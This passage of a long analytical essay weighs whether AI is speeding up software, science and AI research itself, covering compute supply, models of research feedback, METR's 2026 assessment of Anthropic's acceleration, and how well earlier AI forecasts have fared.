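| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3x |

Commits rose 2.8-fold, an increase of 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as review and coordination. An elasticity of 0.25 fits the pattern. They hold human effort at later stages constant, as in the "stay" columns of the table above, so the effect on releases could grow as developers shift their time from writing code to reviewing and publishing it.

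Releases are an imperfect measure too, since a release can now contain more, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not rise in any. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need longer to discover good ones. The data cannot show which explanation is right, and they exclude software that companies build for their own use.

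For scientific research, the equivalent of app usage would be how often other researchers build on a result, which no study here measures. AI is more advanced in software than in any other field, and developers can try out a change within minutes, so a laboratory science would probably turn even less of its extra activity into finished results.

### Whether there will be enough compute to run the models

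Automation on this scale also needs chips for inference. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that the world would have AI chips equivalent to 600 million H100s by 2030 and estimated how many AI workers would need:

3 billion workers × 1/3 of their time × 1/4 of their tasks = 250 million

The last fraction is the share of tasks that people could do remotely, and the estimate allows one H100-equivalent for each full-time remote worker. Epoch AI assumes that at least half of all chips, or 300 million H100-equivalents, will be used for inference. That supply would exceed the requirement by only a fifth.

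The required supply of compute looks achievable. *Largest AI Data Center* gives a figure of 20.2 million H100-equivalents for the end of March 2026. Reaching 600 million by the end of 2030 would take about twofold growth a year, which is slower than the recent growth in sales of compute.

Two later estimates help test the allowance of one chip per worker. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, starts from the roughly 19 trillion tokens a day that GPT-5 produced on about 480,000 H100-equivalents. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, but GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do eight hours' worth of METR's software tasks. Combining these conversions gives 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is about 15 workers per chip and the bottom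 of the interval is just under one, so one chip per worker looks like more than enough for a model like GPT-5, on tasks it can do.

Agents need more compute because they reread long records of their earlier work. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's newest chips could have produced 500 million output tokens a second at the end of 2025 if they had all run Kimi K2.6, a large open model, with 128,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI compute, or roughly 8 million H100-equivalents, so each H100-equivalent could produce about 5.4 million output tokens a day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. At that rate, one H100-equivalent would support about one heavy user. With 25,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output,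 it would support about twelve.

The 2025 estimate would therefore still hold, but only narrowly, if everyone used agents as heavily as those engineers may. Demand for tokens also appears to be growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold. As a result, Epoch AI expects the largest models to become more expensive to use and everyday users to switch to smaller models, which are improving fast.

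Research needs only a small part of this supply. Benjamin Jones puts research and development at about 3% of the economy, and 3% of the inference chips in 2030 would be 9 million H100-equivalents. At 15 digital workers per chip, these could run about 130 million digital workers, far more than the number of people who do research. Larger models and longer tasks could cut the number of digital workers by a factor of ten or more. Even so, giving so many agents useful work would be more difficult than supplying the chips to run them.

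### Dividing the work among many agents

Copying a car factory can double output, but a research team that repeats another team's work adds almost no new knowledge. Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, argues that models of automated research usually leave out this difference. In these models, each doubling of the number of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. To speed up research together, AI agents need different tasks, a way to learn from each other's results, and someone or something to combine them.

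A new AI agent can start with everything another agent knows and can share code and experiment logs immediately, while a new employee needs months of training. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. However, copies of a model currently tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually train agents whose ways of thinking vary more than people's do.

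In early experiments, using several AI agents instead of one improved performance on some tasks and reduced it on others. Fortune (2025) describes a study by Google researchers in which teams of agents performed 39% to 70% worse than single agents on one kind of task, because coordination used up too much of their limited token budget. On financial analysis, where agents could work on many steps in parallel, teams did much better than single agents, especially with a central coordinator. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that developers will train models to divide up work themselves instead of assigning them fixed roles, and that the gains from using several agents will grow as tasks get longer.

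The long-run effect depends on how fast these methods improve. If they keep up with the growing number of agents, Trammell's model behaves like the usual ones. If they improve more slowly than the number of agents grows but faster than the technology the agents are working on, progress still accelerates, but later. If they improve more slowly than that technology, automation may give a field a higher but steady rate of progress. Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time and recording when extra agents begin to duplicate work.

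### A century in a decade, or slow gains

In the best-known optimistic forecast, the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects biology to make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years once powerful AI exists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes a similar argument for technology in general. Human research effort grows by a few per cent a year, while the amount of research that AI can do grows many times over. They conclude that this increase could produce a century of progress in less than a decade, even if ideas keep getting harder to find.

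Amodei accepts that experiments, missing data and regulation will limit progress at first, but expects intelligent systems to find ways around them. Much of the progress in biology came from a few powerful tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and more capable researchers might invent such tools much faster. Amodei also argues that trials take long partly because many drugs have small effects that are hard to detect. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year because the vaccines worked so well.

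The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise them. In a later essay on whether AI could slow science, they point out that the number of scientific papers has grown enormously without a matching rise in progress. If progress is limited by scientists' understanding and attention, a tool that produces more papers could slow it.

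Economists reach a similar conclusion from weak-link models, in which output depends most on the scarcest input. Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. In Jones and Tonetti's model, most past productivity growth comes from machines taking over more tasks. They calculate that if automation had stopped advancing in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth of American business since then would not have happened. When they extend the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assume that the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060.

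The optimists' best reply is that the historical pace of automation is the wrong guide to a technology that can learn almost any task. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Charles Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because it expects automation to come sooner. The weak-link model allows for this, since its growth explodes once machines take over the last human tasks. The model's measure of past automation is also shaky. Jones and Tonetti, who themselves call the measurement "heroic", got it by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each year.

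The sceptics can reply that researchers often have to go through a slow step before they can replace it. A simulated patient could spare researchers a trial, but only after its predictions had matched the results of many real trials. The vaccine example also partly supports the sceptics. Scientists designed Moderna's vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, but testing it took most of the year, so faster design would have saved almost no time.

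The optimistic forecast of a century of progress between December 2026 and December 2036 requires a field to advance ten times as fast throughout. By the formulas, if AI does its tasks 100 times faster, it has to do 91% of the work when *σ* is zero, or 76% when *σ* is 0.5 and money can be reallocated freely. If the acceleration starts only in December 2031, the field has to advance 19 times as fast after that, which raises these shares to 96% and 86%. Mathematics and some software research could plausibly reach these shares. In a laboratory science where half of the spending goes to steps that AI can't speed up, the same calculation gives a speed-up of only 2 to 3.3, so a century of biology in a decade would require AI to replace or automate most of the experiments as well.

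## When AI speeds up AI research

Projections based on compute alone assume that better algorithms depend on more chips. That could stop being true once AI does research on AI. Better algorithms would then let AI do more research on the same chips, which could lead to still better algorithms. The size of this effect would depend on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of experiments.

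### Adding labour to the equation

Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithmic progress leaves out researchers. With researchers included, it becomes

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) (L^a E^(1−a))^λ

*A* is again algorithmic efficiency and *E* the compute for experiments, *β* sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *λ* sets how much faster progress gets when research inputs grow. *L* is research labour, and *a* is its weight relative to compute, between zero and one. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

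g_A ∝ A^(−β) L^(aλ) E^((1−a)λ)

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the developer buys no more chips, so *E* stays fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of a given ability. *L* then grows in proportion to *A*, and

g_A ∝ A^(aλ−β)

Progress accelerates without more compute if *aλ* is greater than *β*. For example, let *a* be 2/3, *λ* be 1 and *β* be 0.5. Doubling efficiency doubles the labour, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^(2/3), or 1.59. It also makes further ideas harder to find, which slows research by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41. Overall, each doubling makes progress about 12% faster. With *β* at 0.8, each doubling would make it about 9% slower, and progress would keep slowing unless compute grew.

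The condition is harder to meet while people still do part of the work, because total labour then grows more slowly than *A*.

### Whether labour can replace experiments

That formula assumes an elasticity of substitution, *σ*, of exactly one between labour and experiment compute. Enough labour could then make up for any shortage of chips. If *σ* is below one, there is a ceiling. Even unlimited labour can raise total research input only to

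(1−a)^(−σ/(1−σ))

times its starting level while compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity *σ* | Ceiling if labour's weight is 1/2 | Ceiling if labour's weight is 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3x | 1.4x |
| 0.5 | 2x | 3x |
| 0.8 | 16x | 81x |
| 1 or more | none | none |

With a ceiling, progress may accelerate for a while, but it cannot keep accelerating without more compute. If *σ* is above one, labour eventually accounts for almost all research output, and the condition for acceleration relaxes to *λ* > *β*.

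Some methods that beat the alternatives in small experiments fall behind at larger scale, as Khatri and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, so even very clever researchers need some large experiments. But better researchers waste fewer experiments. They can also stop a failing run early, write code that uses the chips more fully, and learn more from each result.

The best attempt to measure *σ* was inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to examine how much more compute per researcher these developers bought as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. Their basic model gives a *σ* of 2.58, which would mean labour could easily replace compute. Their other model, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models,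 gives a *σ* of about zero. The data cover only four companies, and many of the staff and compute figures are outside estimates.

Estimates of the returns to research are no more certain. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated *λ*/*β* at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, for the combined quantity that has to exceed one.

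The historical growth rates give another rough estimate. If labour and compute grow steadily, algorithmic progress settles at

g_A = (λ/β)(a g_L + (1−a) g_E)

Suppose compute has grown fivefold a year, staff 1.6-fold (OpenAI's rate) and algorithmic efficiency threefold. If *a* is 2/3, *λ*/*β* is 1.29 and *a*(*λ*/*β*) is 0.86, just below the threshold. The condition would hold if algorithmic efficiency had grown more than about 3.6-fold a year, or eightfold if *a* is 1/2. Published ranges for past algorithmic progress include rates above and below these figures, so we cannot tell from the historical record whether the feedback would sustain itself.

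### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Direct evidence from inside a developer could therefore be very valuable. The most important so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR assigned the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff to the project, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

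METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were about 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Measure of AECI growth since October 2025 | Compared with the earlier rate |
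|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9x |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5x–2.8x |
| Range across methods of analysis | 1.1x–2.9x |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4x |

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

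The estimate also relies on models that Anthropic has not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees gained access to it, but did not ask to try the unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos and no lasting change in the rate. Recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and make that reading harder to defend. Still, it is hard to tell a jump from a faster trend with only a year of data.

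METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause that speed-up. AI still could not, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life". The acceleration therefore seems to come from people working with AI, well before full automation.

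Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers speed up. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

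The redactions alone do not suggest that the result is too high. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below two, and the company considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

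### What a doubling implies for researchers

To double overall progress, AI must speed up researchers much more than twofold. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Effective compute grows through both training compute and better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, any speed-up in effective compute has to come from algorithms. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would need to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, and widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, with *σ* at one. Under that assumption, doubling research speed through labour alone takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner,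 so the labour needed to hold the new pace keeps rising. Cotra's rough estimate for today is a tenfold gain in labour.

The result is sensitive to each assumption. If compute had grown fivefold a year and algorithms had improved threefold, doubling overall progress would require algorithms to improve about 3.5 times as fast, and the labour gain before diminishing returns would be about 12-fold. If *σ* were 0.5 and labour and compute had equal weights, no amount of labour could triple the pace. So if METR is right about both the speed-up and its cause, compute must be a less strict bottleneck than those values imply.

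Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their gain from internal models at about 12-fold, but this evidence is weak. METR (2026) itself criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and said that such questions are hard to answer accurately. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

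Productivity multiples are also easy to misunderstand. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, strictly defines a fourfold gain as one that is as useful to the company as having every employee do everything at four times normal speed without any AI, including thinking, writing and attending meetings. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain for Mythos, Redwood Research thought that a gain of this size was very unlikely.

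Counts of code are more objective but measure only part of the job. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier baseline, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the increase still implies more than a twofold gain in researchers' output under standard economic models if the code is as good and concise as before, though others at METR disagree. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's figures are unaudited and appeared days after the company filed to go public.

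### Google DeepMind's two statements

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work in October. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI was automating some components while people remained involved.

On 29 November, the *Financial Times* published an interview with DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The term here includes AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process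 runs without people.

The two statements conflict less than they seem to. AI can contribute a lot to individual steps without much speeding up the whole process, as Amdahl's law predicts. Four releases in five weeks show a faster schedule, but not necessarily faster growth in ability. The October report also covers an earlier period. It is somewhat better evidence because it formally assesses the question, whereas Kavukcuoglu's reported remarks don't quantify the speed-up.

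The difference from Anthropic may be real, because Anthropic could have better internal models or use them more heavily. But Google and METR may define a significant acceleration differently, and Google might not consider a speed-up near the bottom of METR's range significant.

### The AI Futures Model and its forecast for 2027

METR's figure immediately affected forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, maintains a model in which AI gradually takes over AI research. In simplified form, each step of a simulation works as follows.

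1. People and AI coding agents together supply coding labour, and AI's contribution rises with its ability.
2. Coding labour and compute determine how many experiments the developer can run. Extra coding helps less and less if compute is short.
3. The number of experiments, multiplied by "research taste", gives the amount of useful research. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right lessons from them.
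4. Useful research makes algorithms more efficient, with diminishing returns.
5. More efficient algorithms and more training compute produce a better model, with better coding and better taste, which starts the next step.

Research taste matters most for the feedback loop because it raises the value of every experiment, including those that use scarce chips. The forecasters run the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, which gives a distribution of dates for each milestone. One milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human team without AI.

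In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment to conclude that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Two simple calculations come close to this figure. Adding 80% of the 0.9 by which METR's multiplier exceeds one gives 1.72, and taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

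| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Model runs that match 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the research gain from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | late 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported labour gains | mid-2028 |

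All the forecasters now think the milestone will probably come in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Before the update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster with the earliest dates, gave it only a 50% chance of coming before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems. Several start from METR's estimate, and others extend figures that Anthropic reported about itself. Davidson's model gives its date only if software progress can sustain itself on existing chips, which is the point in dispute. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later than February 2027, because this earlier figure ruled out many of the runs with the steepest growth.

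The filtered forecast depends heavily on unlikely simulations. In August, even the fastest of the group's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November. How much a very surprising measurement should shift a forecast depends on how reliable the measurement is. If METR was five times as likely to report such a speed-up when it was real as when it was not, a 4% prior probability would rise to about 17%. If METR was 20 times as likely, it would rise to about 45%. Filtering the simulations instead treats the speed-up as certain. Lifland and colleagues could reasonably answer that the surprise shows their model was wrong. They list several possible reasons, but call that analysis highly preliminary.

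### How far the evidence reaches

METR's assessment covers one company over about a year. The 2027 forecast depends as much on the 80% attribution to AI as on the doubling, and METR cannot publish its main reasons for that attribution. METR's judgment deserves considerable weight because it knows the redacted evidence and has a good record of reporting results that AI companies would not welcome. To an outside reader, though, it is still a single expert judgment with wide error bars.

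The benchmark evidence also covers the kind of work AI does best. AECI consists of well-specified tasks, and many of its benchmarks are close to saturation. METR says the index's connection to broader ability is uncertain. A developer could double its progress on benchmarks while making much slower progress towards an AI with the taste to run a research programme.

Some of the acceleration might be temporary, if it comes from the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for this reason, but METR's November update on time horizons shows none yet. METR's finding about compute does not rule out reinforcement learning as the cause, because moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning could speed up progress for a time without faster growth in total training compute.

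Public records of algorithmic progress offer less evidence of acceleration. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined series in which anyone can submit improvements. In nanoGPT, contestants train a small language model to a set error as quickly as possible, and in CIFAR-10 they do the same with an image classifier. Both records include contributions from language models, but as of August neither showed a clear acceleration, unlike discoveries of software vulnerabilities and mathematical results. METR found this puzzling because a team had reported in January that a simple AI method improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems the team tried. Contestants have had years to find the easy improvements to these small models, and they lack access to Anthropic's internal models, so the records may understate how much AI is speeding up research at AI developers.

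The most important objection for 2036 is that a shortage of compute could limit further acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year. But Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, so its researchers keep getting more chips for experiments, and a shortage would show only when that growth slowed. METR's finding is therefore good evidence about 2027 but much weaker evidence about the later years of the flat-spending path.

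### What the readings imply for 2036

If DeepMind's October finding holds for the whole industry and AI continues to speed up research only a little overall, the earlier projections for the three compute paths need no change. METR's assessment makes this look less likely, but a speed-up near the bottom of METR's range would change the projections only slightly.

If AI speeds up research, the long-run effect depends on how far labour can replace compute. The table compares four cases, assuming that AI eventually does all the research. The first two use a labour weight of 2/3 and the *λ*/*β* of 1.29 that goes with threefold algorithmic progress. In both, efficiency gains raise ECI at the recent rate of 14 points for each 15-fold increase in effective compute. The third uses a weight of 1/2, for which *λ*/*β* is 1.06.

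| Case | Long-run effect of automated research |
|---|---|
| *σ* = 0.5 | A one-time 4x gain in efficiency, or about 7 ECI points |
| *σ* = 0.8 | A one-time gain of about 290x, or about 29 ECI points |
| *σ* = 1, feedback too weak to sustain itself | Efficiency grows 2.5x a year when compute grows 1.5x, instead of 1.3x |
| *σ* = 1 or more, feedback sustains itself | Progress accelerates even with fixed compute |

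In the first two cases, AI makes progress come sooner, but growth in compute eventually determines the rate of progress again. The flat-spending path would gain about 51 or 73 ECI points by 2036 instead of 44. In the third case, growth in compute still matters, but each increase produces much more progress. After eight years at the rates in the table, algorithms would be more than 100 times as efficient as without automated research. Automated research can therefore change a forecast a great deal even if the condition for self-sustaining acceleration isn't met.

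In the fourth case, the compute path hardly matters. With fixed compute, the equation for *A* reaches infinity after

T = 1 / (g₀(aλ − β))

years, where *g₀* is the growth rate at the start. If algorithms start out improving 2.5 times as fast as the old threefold yearly rate, *g₀* is about 2.7. With *aλ* only 0.1 above *β*, *T* is less than four years. Infinite efficiency is impossible, so the formula must fail before then, and nobody knows at what level. A forecaster who accepts this case cannot use compute trends to say what AI will be able to do in 2036. The main limits on other sciences would then be experiments, equipment and trials.

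The next year or two should help to separate these cases. METR estimates that Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one. With *σ* at 0.5, automated research could bring progress forward by only about half a year in total, so AI may already have contributed as much progress as that case allows. If progress at Anthropic stays at twice the old rate through 2027 and AI is still the main cause, a strict compute bottleneck will be very hard to defend. If progress slows again while the company's compute keeps growing, the forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 will have been based too heavily on one unusual year.

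## How earlier extrapolations have fared

We can already check many older forecasts, and we will soon be able to check those for 2027. Forecasters have been most accurate when they extended a measured trend by a year or two, and least accurate when they predicted when AI would gain abilities it had not yet begun to show, sometimes missing by decades.

### Compute

Epoch AI wrote in its 2025 forecast that extending the 2020 trend in training compute would have predicted the largest run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. The accuracy depends on which of the two pre-GPT-3 trends a forecaster chose. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at 3.2-fold a year gives a run in July 2025 about four times smaller than the estimate for Grok 4, while 6.9-fold a year gives one 11 times larger. Compute grew about 1,700-fold in those five years, so either forecast would at least have shown the scale of the change.

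Since mid-2025, the trend has probably overestimated the largest training run. If no developer has secretly trained a larger model than Grok 4, extrapolating from GPT-3 at fourfold to fivefold growth a year now gives a run 5 to 20 times too large. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) guessed in February, with great uncertainty, that no leading company had used substantially more training compute than GPT-4.5 did, a model released in February 2025. They found that other measures of compute had grown mostly as they had predicted.

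### Benchmarks one year ahead

In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast scores on five benchmarks for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the actual scores. The last column of the table below divides the actual gain by the forecast gain.

| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result | Actual gain / forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
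| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

The largest forecasting error was on Cybench, where many respondents thought developers would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skill. They expected SWE-bench Verified scores to follow the steep middle of an S-curve, but progress slowed.

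Half the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their benchmark forecasts were about as accurate as those of respondents who expected this later, so skill at forecasting next year's scores is poor evidence that someone's predicted date for advanced AI is right.

### The capability forecasts in *AI in 2030*

Epoch AI made its September 2025 forecasts by fitting an S-curve to the best scores on each benchmark over time. The fits do not include compute, so accurate forecasts would support extrapolating benchmark trends but would not show that compute caused those trends.

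| Field | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | SWE-bench Verified solved in 2026 | 80.9% at the end of 2025, probably near its ceiling since |
| Software | RE-Bench solved in 2027 | 1.13 at the end of 2025, where 1.5 counts as solved |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath solved "as early as 2027" | 97.6% on the hardest tier in September 2026 |
| Mathematics | Substantive results proved without help, plausibly before 2030 | Hundreds of results by October 2026 |
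| Biology | PoseBusters, on how small molecules bind to proteins, solved within a few years | Too early to score |
| Biology | Open-ended questions on laboratory methods solved by 2030 | Too early to score |

Solving SWE-bench Verified has to mean scoring about 90%, because between 5% and 10% of its problems are probably faulty. By the end of 2025, the models that Epoch AI had tested had solved 87% of the problems between them. The best ECI score then rose by about 11 points in nine months, to 166 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A gain that large should have been enough to reach about 90% on SWE-bench Verified.

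Epoch AI also predicted that AI assistants would raise productivity in desk-based research by at least 10% to 20% by 2030. Software development may already have passed that minimum, judging by the gains that He et al. and Demirer et al. measured.

In biology, the closest thing to an early result is a change in OpenAI's risk ratings. Respondents to the AI Digest survey doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help, and gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats from medium to high during 2025. OpenAI did raise it. But the randomised trial with novices found little or no benefit in the laboratory, so models may have learned to answer biology questions sooner than forecasters expected without making people much better at experiments.

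### FrontierMath

The best model scored 2% on FrontierMath in late 2024, before OpenAI's o3 raised the record to 24%. Epoch AI added a harder set of problems, Tier 4, in July 2025. The best score on it was then about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026).

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, according to *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98% and specifies version 2 of the tier, so the comparison with 2025 is not exact. Later that month, henry reported that Astra had solved the only Tier 4 problem that no model had yet solved.

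Epoch AI's "as early as 2027" was therefore at least three months too late. Other forecasts missed by much more. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews the forecasts Todd made in August 2025 for LEAP, a forecasting panel. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, expecting FrontierMath scores of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026.

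Forecasters were even further off about what such scores would mean for research. The mathematicians Epoch AI cited expected that a model able to solve FrontierMath would check calculations, test conjectures and do routine technical work. Epoch AI warned that the benchmark might overstate mathematical ability, since some numerical answers might be found by brute force. It gave "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as an example of a task on which models were not yet improving much. Thirteen months later, OpenAI published hundreds of new results, and in November Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

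The largest error comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites. Their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by December 2027 and had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

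Epoch AI's next test, which Burnham describes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, consists of 68 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Models have to prove or disprove each one in Lean within a fixed budget. A high score would itself be a research result, so there would be less need to guess what it implies.

### Revenue, use and public concern

Forecasts about the wider world have been too high in some cases and too low in others. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only a small part of the error. Many respondents had in mind growth of at most threefold, which would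 have given $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion.

Forecasts for 2026 were also too low. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but Todd reports that they passed $100 billion by July. People also used AI for 5.7% of tasks at work at the end of 2025, while most forecasters had predicted 4%.

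Public opinion moved much less. Survey respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Some had predicted that concern over jobs would surge, but it did not. Most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh's summary that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect advanced AI soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it late. Revenue does not fit that summary well. None of these forecasts were about the speed of scientific research, so we cannot use them to determine whether past forecasters would have predicted it correctly.

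### Dates for advanced AI

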